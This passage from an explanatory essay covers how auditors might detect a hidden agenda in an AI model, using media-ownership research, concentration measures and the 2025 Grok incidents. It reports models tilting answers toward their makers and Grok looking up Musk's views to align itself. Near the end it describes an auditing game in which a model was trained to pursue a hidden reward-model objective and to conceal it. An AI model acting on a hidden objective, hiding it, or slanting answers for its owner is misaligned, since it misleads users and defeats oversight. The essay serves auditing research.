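The test questions can also alter the profile. After an account has asked 20 questions about a stadium bond, the assistant may tailor its answers to someone very interested in municipal debt. Spreading the questions over many accounts reduces this problem. It also gives the auditor more independent data, because all the answers to one account share the same history.

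Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, tested how closely simulated chatbot users resemble real ones. They paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts, and sent the same prompts to the same models without any user information. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without user information, but 35% of the time in real users' accounts.

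The researchers then simulated users in three ways, giving the model either a random past conversation from a public collection, a past conversation relevant to the question, or a short description of a person. The descriptions came closest to the variety of answers that real users received, though they often produced more. The other two methods produced too little variety.

Puppets can receive answers as varied as those real users get, but with different content. Puppets described as retirees, for example, could hear more about house prices than real retirees do, because a one-line description makes age more prominent than years of ordinary chats would. Wang and colleagues suggest calibrating puppets with data from real users. For the stadium assistant, the auditor could ask a few dozen real retirees, parents and shop owners to ask it the same questions from their own accounts. If the real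 users' answers mention the cost and the puppets' answers don't, the simulation probably caused the omission.

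## What research on media owners shows about common agendas

Researchers faced a version of this problem long before chatbots existed. A company that owns thirty local newspapers can tailor each one to its town and still have all thirty favour something the company wants. Each paper's readers are a segment, the fit between a paper and its town is accommodation, and any further lean the papers have in common is a shared tilt. People who study media owners usually know who owns the outlets, and sometimes know roughly what the owner stands to gain. An auditor of the stadium assistant would have to find these things out.

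In a few cases, comparing an owner's outlets quickly reveals a common agenda. *Slopaganda* (2025), a paper on propaganda and generative AI, describes how Sinclair, which owns local television stations across the United States, sent its presenters a script that they could not change without risking their careers. Viewers in each city heard it from a local presenter they knew. A reporter for the website Deadspin noticed that presenters in distant cities were saying oddly similar things. Owners can also favour a cause without using a script, and similarities between their outlets are then much harder to interpret.

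### Slant that follows the readers

The main obstacle to inferring an owner's goal from the slant of the owner's outlets is that reader demand could also explain the slant. Suppose an owner leans right and so do all thirty of the owner's newspapers. The owner may have told the editors what to print. But if the towns they serve are conservative, right-leaning papers sell better there, and an owner who cared only about money would have produced the same thirty papers.

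Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant*, compared the political slant of American daily newspapers with the slant that would have earned each paper the most money. To measure actual slant, they found phrases that one party's members of Congress used much more often than the other's, such as "death tax" among Republicans and "estate tax" among Democrats, and scored each newspaper by how closely its language resembled either party's. To estimate the most profitable slant, they compared each paper's sales in more and less Republican neighbourhoods, which shows how strongly readers prefer news that matches their politics.

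Readers did prefer like-minded news, and the papers responded strongly. Readers' preferences accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in slant, while the owner's identity accounted for far less. In the working-paper version, Gentzkow and Shapiro also found no significant correlation between owners' ideology and their papers' slant. These findings called into question a traditional assumption of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which limits how many American broadcasters one company may own. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out in a presentation of the work that the FCC had assumed that who owns an outlet and what views it expresses go together.

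The result is good evidence that most owners were not imposing their party politics on their papers, but it is weaker evidence about agendas in general. This is partly because the analysis explains only differences between papers. If every owner would gain from lower business taxes, and every paper therefore supported them, the papers would not differ on the subject and the analysis would show no effect of ownership. An auditor who only compares a chatbot's answers to different audiences with each other would likewise miss a push that reaches every audience equally.

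The slant index also compares a paper's language with that of two parties, but an owner's interests may be much narrower than party politics. An owner with land next to a planned stadium could match each paper's politics to its town's readers and interfere only in stories about the stadium, which would hardly affect the index.

### When the owner changes

A takeover helps separate the owner's influence from reader demand, because the owner changes suddenly while the audience stays much the same. If coverage changes too, and similar outlets that kept their owners don't change in the same way, the audience's tastes are an unlikely cause. This comparison is a difference-in-differences design, which Jiang and colleagues also used for chatbots with and without an operator's goal.

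Martin and McCrain (2019) studied stations that Sinclair bought in 2017. They analysed over 7 million news segments from more than 700 American stations and compared the acquired stations with others in the same local markets, where viewers lived in the same places and journalists had the same events to cover. After the purchase, the share of programming about national politics rose by about three percentage points, or roughly a quarter, mostly replacing coverage of local politics. The stations' language also moved to the right by about one standard deviation of the distribution across stations. If that distribution is a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a station from the middle to a position further right than 84% of stations.

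The acquired stations lost a small share of their audience relative to their rivals, so viewer demand probably doesn't explain the changes in their coverage. National news is cheaper for a large owner, because a segment about Washington can run on every station it owns, while a segment about one city's school board is useful only in that city. Saving money could therefore explain the shift to national politics without any political goal. It explains the shift to the right less well, because a cheap national segment could as easily lean left or not lean at all.

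The French businessman Vincent Bolloré took over the Canal+ television group in 2015. In *Hosting Media Bias*, Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2022) studied the effect on its channels, using data on 6.3 million radio and television shows from 2002 to 2020. They identified the political leaning, if any, of all 309,416 guests and measured each political group's airtime. On the news channel CNews, guests from the radical right had 7.4% of the airtime in 2013–14. By 2019–20 their share had roughly tripled, rising by nearly 15 percentage points. The researchers again used a difference-in-differences method, so a general rise in the radical right's presence on French television should not account for the change. A viewer can't judge this kind of guest selection from one programme.

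The French study also examines how an owner's wishes could affect what is broadcast. Some presenters work for several channels, so the researchers could check whether the same presenter gave time to different political groups on different channels. A later version, *Political Bias in the Media* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2025), attributes three quarters of the differences in political coverage to the outlets' decisions and only a minor part to journalists' own preferences. The 2022 version put more emphasis on the journalists. An editor may make an outlet's decisions to serve its audience rather than its owner, which is why the takeover matters. After it, many journalists left, and those who stayed mostly adapted to the new editorial direction. Salary data show that their compliance cost the new owner almost nothing.

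That finding suggests that a search for instructions can miss an agenda. A presenter who has watched colleagues leave may not need to be told whom to invite. An investigator who found no order to favour the radical right in the company's memos could therefore be wrong to conclude that the owner had no influence.

A takeover still doesn't reveal the owner's motive. A new owner may move a channel to the right out of conviction, or because many right-wing viewers have no channel they like. In the second case the owner is following demand after all, only from a different audience. Martin and McCrain's loss of viewers counts against this explanation for Sinclair, at least in the short run. For CNews, one would want to know whether Bolloré would have been equally happy with a left-wing channel that made the same money. (A later section considers how to use a change of owner or of instructions to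 study an AI system.)

### When the owner has something to gain

Some researchers start from a specific interest of the owner and test whether it affects coverage of that subject. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996, which among other things loosened the limits on how many television stations one company could own, was an unusually good case because only some newspapers belonged to companies that owned stations and would profit from the change.

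Gilens and Hertzman (2000), in *Corporate ownership and news bias*, tested the claim that corporate owners lead newsrooms to play down the problems of concentrated media ownership. They compared how the two groups of newspapers covered this part of the Act and found substantial differences that followed the owners' financial interests.

Unlike in Gentzkow and Shapiro's design, the researchers here named the interest first, and it has little to do with left and right, so readers' party politics can't easily explain the pattern. It is also hard to believe that readers of the papers with television interests happened to want kinder coverage of station ownership limits. The main weakness is that nobody assigned television stations to newspaper companies at random. Companies that own both may be larger or employ different sorts of editors, and there was no change of owner to show what the same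 papers would have written otherwise.

Snider and Page's *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands* examines another provision of the same Act, which gave existing television broadcasters free use of spectrum worth between $11 billion and $70 billion. Opponents called it a giveaway, and the broadcasters lobbied against them. Snider and Page conclude that the owners' economic interests affected news coverage, despite the professional norm that keeps the business side out of the newsroom. They urge caution in generalizing, because the stakes for these owners were extraordinarily high. That caution seems right, since an owner may interfere once in a decade, when billions depend on it, and leave the journalists alone the rest of the time. A study of ordinary coverage would then correctly find that ownership makes little difference.

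Gilens and Hertzman needed newspapers with nothing to gain for their comparison. Similarly, an auditor who compares the stadium assistant with its rivals needs rivals that don't share its slant.

### Why papers with one owner may still disagree

If owners impose their views, newspapers should become more alike after one company buys another. *Viewpoint Diversity and Media Consolidation* (Ho and Quinn, 2009) tested this with more than 1,600 editorial positions that 25 leading American newspapers took between 1988 and 2004.

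Editorials on different subjects are hard to compare. In an article for Stanford Law School, Ho and Quinn explained that they used editorials about US Supreme Court decisions and recorded whether each one agreed with the majority or the minority of the justices. Different newspapers comment on the same cases, and the justices' votes show how the cases relate to one another. A newspaper that keeps siding with the most liberal justices when the Court divides must be fairly liberal itself. A statistical model turns these positions into a score for each newspaper and tracks it over time.

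Ho and Quinn then examined five mergers and acquisitions and found no consistent effect. Some newspapers' views converged after they came under one owner, some stayed where they were, and some moved further apart.

These results count against a simple rule that common ownership produces common opinions. However, five mergers are a small sample, and an owner's business interests would not usually show in editorials about the Supreme Court. Those editorials are also openly opinion, while the agenda in the 1996 case concerned what the news pages played down. An owner may also have a commercial reason to give two newspapers in one city different politics. Papers with the same politics compete for the same readers, so a company that owns both can sell more copies if one is liberal and the other conservative. It could do this and still have both papers soften their coverage of a law that it wants.

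Competition also seems to matter. *Media Ownership and News Coverage of International Conflict* finds that newspapers with the same owner tend to cover conflicts similarly, but less so where the local market offers more varied hard news. Market pressure influences coverage more in countries with a free press, and common ownership influences it more in countries without one. The owner effect could therefore be weak among American dailies but stronger for a source whose audience has few alternatives.

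### Local-looking sites with one backer

In all these cases the public could find out who owned the outlets. Hundreds of American websites make that harder. They look like local newspapers and have names such as southindynews.com, but they belong to networks with a political purpose. People in the news business call them "pink slime", after a filler used in ground beef.

By June 2024, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had counted 1,265 sites that present themselves as neutral local news but are backed by, or tied to, partisan groups or hostile governments (*Sad Milestone*, 2024). The latest count of daily local newspapers in the United States, from 2023, was 1,213. NewsGuard's list includes sites that serve the left, sites that serve the right and sites run by a Russian propagandist, so the total doesn't represent one agenda. It also doesn't measure how many people read the sites,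 and a new website costs far less than a newspaper.

Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) found that 45% of the sites were aimed at places in swing states, which either party might win. That pattern is suspicious for local journalism, because the seven most contested states in 2024 have less than a fifth of the country's population. Even with Ohio and Florida, which were also frequent targets, they together have less than a third of the population. But Illinois, which is not a swing state, heads Axios' list of the most frequent targets.

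Columbia Journalism Review's *The rise of partisan local newsrooms* distinguishes the networks, which hide their funding and publish stories generated by algorithm, from partisan newsrooms that have real connections to the places they cover and often do solid reporting. Readers who know that a newsroom is conservative can take that into account. The networks are closer to a hidden agenda as defined earlier, because their local appearance conceals a purpose readers would want to know about.

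Comparing many sites at once can reveal a network. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) followed 40,325 stories published mainly by unreliable and mixed-reliability sites. An algorithm inferred from how the stories spread which sites were influencing one another, and the researchers grouped closely linked sites. One group contained 338 sites with innocuous local names. Records showed that all of them had registered their web addresses through the same company, and further investigation found that one firm, Metric Media, owned and operated them all. Metric Media produces stories by algorithm and promotes right-wing views.

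The largest group in the same analysis had 885 members, linked mostly by news about the Kardashians. They were mainstream and tabloid outlets that published the same celebrity stories because readers like them. The method therefore found both sites that shared an owner and sites that only covered the same popular subject, and the shared stories alone were not enough to distinguish them. As with the Russian accounts, outside records identified the owner. The comparison was still valuable because it showed which 338 registrations to look up.

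These networks matter to an audit of chatbots because chatbots draw on web content. Lawfare describes state-backed propaganda outlets that imitate legitimate media, often with the primary purpose of getting false claims into AI models. In September 2026, NewsGuard reported that chatbots were citing partisan sites that look like local news outlets. A chatbot that cites these sites can pass on a backer's agenda to every audience segment, even if neither its provider nor its operator has one. It may also make the sites more effective, because a reader who might wonder who runs an unfamiliar local news site is less likely to wonder when its name appears in a list of sources beneath a fluent answer.

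### From market shares to attention

The studies of owners ask whether somebody has used their influence. Regulators often ask an easier question, which is how much influence somebody could have. They start from market shares, such as the percentage of all news traffic that goes to each owner's websites. The *Herfindahl–Hirschman index* (HHI) summarizes these shares by adding up their squares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

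Here *s*₁ is the first owner's share in percent, and *n* is the number of owners. The index is close to 0 if many small owners divide the market and 10,000 if one owner has all of it. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the *effective number of owners*, which is how many equally large owners would produce the same index.

If a region has ten news sites, each with 10% of the traffic and a different owner, the index is 10 × 10² = 1,000, which corresponds to ten effective owners. If a reporter then discovers that one company owns four of the sites, that company's share is 40%, so the index is 40² + 6 × 10² = 2,200 and the effective number of owners falls to about 4.5. The index changes even though nothing on the sites has, because the first calculation counted one company as four owners.

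Carragher (2026) grouped 9,761 news websites this way in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* and calculated the index for 77 countries. In the median country, the index was 1.3 times as high by owner as by website. Looking only at the total can also mislead. Britain has 215 identified owners and an index of 1,877, while Turkey has 26 owners and a lower index of 1,360. The BBC's 40% share of British traffic contributes 1,600 of Britain's 1,877 points. Whether that is worrying depends on how independent the BBC is, which cannot be calculated from traffic.

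A more basic problem is that market shares don't account for what else each person reads, and an outlet's influence depends on that. The economist Andrea Prat shows this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, using an imaginary country of 20 million people who each spend an hour a week on every news source they use.

| Group | People | Sources |
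|---|---|---|
| First | 10 million | Channel 1 only |
| Second | 5 million | Channel 2 and one newspaper |
| Third | 5 million | Channel 2, another newspaper and two online sources |

Channel 1 is more powerful than Channel 2, although their ratings don't show it. Both have 10 million viewers, but Channel 1 is the only source of news for half the country, while everyone who watches Channel 2 can check it against another source.

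Prat therefore begins with the individual. If person *i* spends *h*ᵢₛ hours on source *s* and *H*ᵢ hours on news altogether, the source has a share *h*ᵢₛ / *H*ᵢ of that person's attention. The source's *attention share* is the average of this fraction over all *N* people:

*α*ₛ = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ (*h*ᵢₛ / *H*ᵢ)

Channel 1 has all the attention of half the population, so its attention share is 50%. Channel 2 has half the attention of one quarter of the population and a quarter of the attention of another quarter, so its share is 12.5% + 6.25% = 18.75%. An owner's attention share is the sum of the shares of its outlets, whether newspapers, channels or websites.

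That ability to combine different media is an advantage over older rules. In 2003 the FCC tried to combine them with a Diversity Index, which gave every outlet of the same type in a city equal weight, so the *New York Times* counted for as much as the *Staten Island Advance*. A court struck it down. According to Prat, ordinary competition law doesn't solve the problem either, because it is concerned with whether a merger would raise prices. A newspaper and a news channel hardly compete on price, so one company could buy both without objection on those grounds, even if many people get their news from nowhere else.

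Prat's *media power index* turns an attention share into votes. A simple version of the reasoning goes as follows. Two candidates are running, and honest coverage would give the weaker one a share *σ* of the vote. An owner with attention share *α* now has all its outlets support the weaker candidate, while everyone else reports honestly. Suppose people believe what they read and don't allow for the owner's bias. The weaker candidate then receives *α* + (1 − *α*)*σ* of the vote, and draws level when this equals one half. Solving for *σ* shows that the owner can overturn an honest margin of up to

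power = *α* / (1 − *α*)

as long as *α* is below one half. From one half upwards, the index is 1, and the owner can decide any election.

Channel 2's attention share is 18.75%, so its index is 0.1875 / 0.8125, or about 0.23. Its owner could help the weaker candidate tie a race the candidate would have lost by 23 percentage points under honest coverage, roughly 61.5% to 38.5%. Channel 1's index is 1. These are upper limits, because real voters have loyalties, talk to one another and often discount a source they know is partisan.

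### Capacity and use

A high index therefore measures only the capacity to promote a common agenda. Channel 1 would score 1 whether its journalists were scrupulous or corrupt, so concentration is not evidence that such an agenda exists.

There are still reasons to expect some connection between the two. Prat describes a government that wants to suppress a damaging story. Each outlet that stays silent gives up the revenue from a scoop, so the government has to compensate them all. As an invented example, if a scoop is worth $1 million and the government has $5 million in money or favours to offer, it can silence four independent owners but not eight. Something like this happened in Peru under President Fujimori, whose security chief kept detailed records of payments to most of the country's television networks and newspapers. Prat also reports that leaders stay in office for about five years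 on average in countries where the five largest newspapers have less than 75% of the audience, and for over ten years where they have more. The causation could run the other way, though, because a leader who stays for ten years has time to transfer newspapers to allies.

Journalists' own reports come a little closer to showing that owners use their influence. Carragher compared ownership concentration in 55 countries with a survey in which journalists rated how much influence owners had on their work. The correlation was 0.32 with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) and 0.36 with the largest owner's share, and it remained after adjusting for national income, internet access and population. These moderate correlations show that journalists tend to report more influence from owners where fewer people own the news. They don't show what the owners wanted or whether the audience received a different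 story.

### Concentration in AI answers

Researchers have recently begun to apply these measures to AI systems. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined more than 366,000 citations that 12 models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google gave to real users in spring 2025. About 9% of the citations were to news outlets, and a few outlets received most of these. The top 20 outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models. All three companies' models cited left-leaning outlets more than right-leaning ones. Yang judged an outlet's leaning by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared its articles on Twitter.

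The study also tests the reader-demand explanation. Users saw answers from two models side by side and chose the better one. In 1,534 comparisons, the political leaning of the cited outlets made no significant difference to their choice. If users don't reward a slant, it is harder to argue that it exists to please them. But the test pools all users, so opposite preferences among conservatives and liberals, like those Gentzkow and Shapiro found among readers, could have cancelled out.

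Carragher went further and grouped the cited outlets by owner. Five AI products answered common search questions, and for each one he compared the concentration of its citations with the concentration of ordinary web traffic. Citations were more concentrated for all five. Grouped by owner, the median ratio ran from 1.11 for Grok to 1.79 for Gemini. The systems also agreed with one another about which outlets to cite more than the outlets' popularity would predict. (Yang found that different companies' models cited rather different outlets, but he compared how often they cited each one, while Carragher compared rankings within each country.)

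Carragher compared the possible effect with that of a merger. In October 2026 Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner and, by his measure, raised the concentration of American news by 9.9%. Concentration would rise by 33.3% if all search traffic passed through Google's AI Overviews and readers' attention followed the citations. Neither condition holds at present. People click on only about one citation in twenty, and nobody has yet tracked whether traffic comes to follow citations over time.

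Some of the concentration may arise because each AI answer cites only a few sources. But a system that cites three outlets at a time could still cite many different outlets over thousands of answers, so this limit matters mainly if the system keeps citing the same three. The data are also incomplete, since the questions were mostly in English and only 1,653 of the 4,584 cited news websites had a known owner.

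In a second collection of answers, which includes questions in other languages, citations differed by audience. When people asked in their own country's language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the gap. A Russian speaker and an English speaker can therefore ask about the same event and get answers that rely on different owners' reporting. A search in Russian will naturally find more of what the Russian state publishes, so the gap need not reflect a preference for the state. State-controlled outlets also received about as many citations as their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets of similar size received only 0.61 times as many.

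These figures cover the owners of the outlets an assistant cites, but not the company that runs the assistant. Suppose the third group in Prat's imaginary country, the 5 million people with four sources each, stop visiting those sources and ask one assistant to summarize them instead. The assistant cites the same four outlets in the same proportions as before, so the HHI of its citations does not change. But a single system now determines what these people learn from each outlet. Its attention share is 25%, higher than that of Channel 2 or any newspaper in the country, and its power index is 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. A regulator who grouped only the cited outlets by owner would miss the assistant's power, and even one who measured it would have to compare the summaries to learn whether anyone was using it.

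## From a shared tilt to a goal: evidence of purpose

Even if every stadium answer tilts the same way relative to several baselines, the tilt may not come from anybody's goal. To make the case that it does, the auditor has to rule out innocent explanations, show that the tilt follows the suspected beneficiary's interest, and show that something in the system or the organization behind it causes the answers to favor that interest.

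A shared tilt alone should make an auditor only slightly more confident that there is a goal, because many other things cause tilts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the auditor starts by giving a goal a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a shared tilt would appear 95% of the time with a goal and 50% of the time without one. Finding the tilt multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, which raises the chance to only 17%. A further result that is 80% likely with a goal and 20% likely without one multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the chance to 46%. The best tests look for results that a system without a goal would rarely produce. The auditor can multiply the factors like this only if the tests have different weaknesses. A model that learned from its training data to favor stadiums might appear to have a goal on several tests for that same reason.

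### Ruling out innocent causes

Audience demand is the easiest rival explanation to test. If the assistant leaves out the cost because residents don't seem interested in it, it should mention the cost to a resident who is. The auditor can ask as a retiree who worries about property tax. If the answer still leaves out interest payments, audience demand doesn't explain the omission.

An assistant trained to keep people engaged may favor the bond because it is generally cheerful, but then it should be equally cheerful about a swimming pool or a stadium in another city. (Ibrahim and colleagues tested a similar explanation for feeds with 48 simulations of a popularity-driven TikTok.) The tilt could also come from the articles the assistant finds online. To test this, the auditor can turn off web search and paste in ten articles, five for the bond and five against. If the tilt remains, it did not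 come from what the assistant found online.

Training data is harder to rule out. The auditor can put the same questions to the provider's model without the city's instructions. If the tilt disappears, those instructions caused it. If it remains, it comes from the model, and the auditor can't yet tell whether it is an accident of training or something the provider wanted.

The remaining possibility is that the bond is a good deal. To test this, the auditor can write one version of the loan terms in which the stadium is a bargain and another in which the city pays twice the usual interest. An honest assistant should advise against the bond in the second version. An assistant that favours the bond whatever the terms is not basing its advice on the evidence.

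Even if none of the five explanations accounts for the tilt, there may be a sixth that nobody has thought of. The auditor therefore also needs results that would be expected if the tilt served a goal.

### Where the beneficiary has a stake

If the construction firm is behind the tilt, the tilt should appear where the firm stands to gain and not on similar topics where it doesn't. Suppose the firm would build the stadium but has no part in a planned library. The city's assistant scores +0.6 on the stadium bond and +0.1 on the library bond, while other assistants score +0.3 and +0.1. The city's assistant favours the stadium over the library by 0.5, and the others favour it by 0.2, so 0.3 is left for the stake to explain. (These numbers are invented too.)

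Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, ran a large test of this kind on AI companies. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss them, using 25 different prompts. AI judges scored how favourable each reply was to the company in the story. The researchers then fitted the model

*Y* = *μ* + *α* + *β* + *γ* + *ν* + *θχ* + error

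where *Y* is the score and *μ* the overall average. The next four terms allow for the fact that some models are kinder in general (*α*), some stories are less damaging (*β*), some judges are more generous (*γ*) and some prompts invite milder answers (*ν*). The term *χ* is ½ when the story concerns the model's own maker and −½ when it doesn't, so *θ* measures the extra kindness a company's models show towards that company. A value of 1 would mean total praise for the maker and total condemnation of everyone else.

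*θ* was 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI, values that chance alone would almost never produce. The researchers found no such effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The differences are too small for anyone to notice in one conversation. At all four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model was the least partial. Finke and Casper can't say whether that is progress, a coincidence or a sign that newer models recognize tests.

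The result shows that the tilt follows the maker's interest, but Finke and Casper leave the cause open. A company may have intended the tilt. Anthropic's published principles for Claude, for example, include caution about harming Anthropic's reputation. A company may also have caused it by accident, perhaps by training on its employees' writing, which tends to be kind to the employer. Or the model may have developed the tendency by itself. A test of stakes can therefore show who benefits from a tilt without showing that anyone intended it.

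A tilt can look like an owner's agenda but fail the test for one. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of American politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. A classifier estimated from each sentence whether its author supported conservatives or liberals. Nine in ten biographies of Republicans leaned further right in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, compared with about half of those of Democrats. Since Elon Musk owns xAI and has spent heavily on Republican campaigns, an auditor might conclude without further testing that the tilt reflects his agenda.

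The shift turned out to depend on each politician's own views. For those with a voting record in Congress, scored from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), it was roughly

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

A conservative at +0.6 moves 0.20 to the right, while a liberal at −0.6 moves 0.07 to the left. A writer trying to help Republicans would have little reason to make biographies of the most liberal Democrats sound more sympathetic to liberals. Koch and Posztos also checked whether the shift was larger in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money. The 27 Republicans in races where it had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, and 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money shifted by 0.156. The difference could easily be due to chance.

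This counts against the idea that Grokipedia favours the candidates Musk funded. It is weaker evidence about broader goals, because the groups are small and Musk might want every Republican to do well. The 0.067 also means a politician in the exact centre still moves slightly right. The classifier can't distinguish an author who takes a politician's side from one who describes the politician's positions in more detail.

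### When the interest changes

Studies of media takeovers used a change of owner to separate the owner's influence from the audience's. An auditor could likewise compare the assistant's answers about the stadium bond before and after a key event. The construction firm might sign a contract to run the city's assistant, for example, or lose the stadium contract to a rival. The vote may be the most useful event. Once the bond has passed or failed, leaving out its cost can no longer affect the result, so an assistant steered to pass the bond should stop doing so, while one that omits the cost out of habit will continue. The vote fixes the outcome and so puts Ward and colleagues' test into practice. The comparison isn't conclusive, because an official may still want to defend the decision afterwards, and residents may ask different questions once the vote is over.

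To use such dates, an auditor needs answers from both before and after them, so monitoring has to start early. Kröger and Barkett's method, which tests for a change in the overall meaning of a chatbot's answers, suits this job. In a trial based on Grok 4's actual standing instructions, it classified all 50 comparisons correctly, including 13 in which nothing had changed.

An auditor who tests every week at the 5% level has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm in a year. The Bonferroni correction controls this risk. A real change can also have an innocent cause, because providers update their models without notice. The auditor should therefore ask about the library on the same days. An update that makes the assistant more cheerful should affect its answers about both projects, while a change in the firm's interest should affect only its answers about the stadium.

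Musk, Grok's owner, sometimes announced changes to it himself. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk objected and promised to "fix that by morning". According to the public radio station WUSF (2025), the answer then became low fertility rates, which matches his own view. Fortune (2025) reported that a change to Grok's instructions that same July directed it to assume that some media information is biased, and that users complained of a new tilt to the right. The Decoder adds that some of the changes covered in the *New York Times* analysis came directly after Musk's complaints.

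A person with power over Grok said what he wanted, and its answer changed to match. Circumstantial evidence is rarely stronger than this. It is better evidence of a goal than of a hidden goal, because he stated it publicly, although many of Grok's users won't have read his posts. The outputs alone would have been a poor guide to what he wanted, because many of the answers in that analysis had moved the other way.

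### When a different message would work better

Something with a goal changes its method when the method stops working. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a stream fails the test because it would stay put if the stream moved. Carroll and colleagues suggest using adaptation as a measure of intent. If a system keeps changing its behaviour in ways that preserve its influence over a person, planning is a reasonable explanation.

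For the bond, the auditor can vary whether the important fact helps or hurts the case for a new stadium. In one set of documents, the new stadium is expensive. In another, it costs less than repairing the old one. In a third, engineers have found that the old stadium's roof is unsafe, which is bad news but a reason to build. The auditor pastes one set into each conversation, asks for advice, and checks whether the answer includes the important fact.

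| Explanation | New stadium is expensive | New stadium is cheaper than repairs | Old roof is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches residents' usual interests | Leaves it out | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
| Prefers cheerful news | Leaves it out | Includes it | Leaves it out |
| Gives fair advice | Includes it | Includes it | Includes it |
| Wants the bond to pass | Leaves it out | Includes it | Includes it |

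Each explanation predicts a different row. A model that favors stadiums in general would also produce the last row, so the auditor should repeat the exercise with a stadium that another firm would build.

An easier test needs no documents. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent that intends an outcome also intends the steps that help bring it about, and would skip a step that was no longer needed. Leaving out the cost serves no purpose when a resident can no longer affect the vote, so the auditor could compare answers to residents who haven't voted with answers to residents who say they have already voted by post. If the answers leave out the cost only for residents who haven't voted, the omission is very unlikely to be an accident.

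The operator may still have a goal even if the assistant tells both groups the same thing. An official who wants the bond to pass might write one blunt instruction that applies to everybody, then rewrite it when polls show that it isn't working. The assistant wouldn't adapt within a conversation, but the organization would adapt over time, and the auditor would see this only over weeks of monitoring.

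*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that any system with inputs and outputs can be described as if it had a goal, and argues that whether the goal is meaningful depends on a reference point that somebody has to choose. No experiment can settle what deserves the word "goal", but an auditor can test which description of an assistant better predicts its outputs. "This assistant wants the bond to pass" predicts the last row of the table, "this assistant likes cheerful news" predicts a different row, and the auditor can check which prediction is right.

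### Grok in May and July 2025

Sometimes a company's explanation, or a look at the system's working, makes such inferences unnecessary, as two incidents at xAI show.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked it about unrelated topics, such as baseball or the renaming of a streaming service. Associated Press' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025) notes that the remarks echoed views Musk had posted. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Chatbots normally vary their answers, but Grok kept making nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had programmed it to give that response.

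xAI confirmed this almost two days after the change. It said that an employee had made an unauthorized modification, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's standing instructions and to stop staff changing them without review. In February it had also blamed an employee, that time for an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

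So direct evidence showed that a deliberate human change had caused the remarks, but not whose goal they served. xAI disclosed neither the employee's name nor how the change worked, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. Grok described its alleged instructions to users, but a chatbot can invent such things. The employee may have shared Musk's views, wanted to please him, or had some other motive, and nothing public shows that Musk asked for the change. The incident came to light because the change was clumsy. If Grok had made the same remarks only to people who asked about South Africa, far fewer users would have thought them odd.

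The July incident gave outsiders better evidence of the mechanism but hardly any of intent. The programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and demanded a one-word answer. Willison (2025) describes in *Grok* how the visible reasoning showed the model searching X for Musk's posts on the subject before it answered "Israel". For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

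Grok readily repeated its standing instructions, which did not tell it to follow Musk, though a secret instruction to do so was the obvious suspicion. They told it to look for sources representing all sides. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran a broader search and produced a table of arguments. He guessed that Grok could identify Musk as its maker's owner and searched for Musk's views when asked for its own opinion.

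xAI's explanation was much the same. It said that the model reasons that an AI has no opinions, and then looks up what xAI or Musk has said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025), the company also said that this was not the policy it wanted and that it was working on a fix to the model itself.

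If that account is accurate, Grok had a tendency that served its owner's views without anyone having asked for it. The tendency might even have passed some tests of purpose, since a change in Musk's opinion would presumably have changed the answers. An auditor with only the answers could well have accused xAI of writing a secret instruction, and would have been wrong. (The story has a small sequel. When Finke and Casper showed a later model, Grok 4.3, an article about the episode and asked whether to treat xAI differently, it recommended no changes and called xAI's response a net positive.)

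### What inside access adds

Outsiders could follow the July incident because Grok displayed its reasoning. To study what fuller access would reveal, researchers use *auditing games*, in which one team plants a secret in a model and other teams try to find it.

In the best-known game, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, which rate a model's answers during training. The model held 52 false beliefs about what raises these scores, and further training taught it to hide them. One was that recipes score better with chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate. Another, according to *Diff Mining* (2026), was that answers in Spanish score better if they mention a colour. Each resulting habit looks like a harmless quirk, but a single goal explains them all, which makes the model a good small-scale example of a common agenda.

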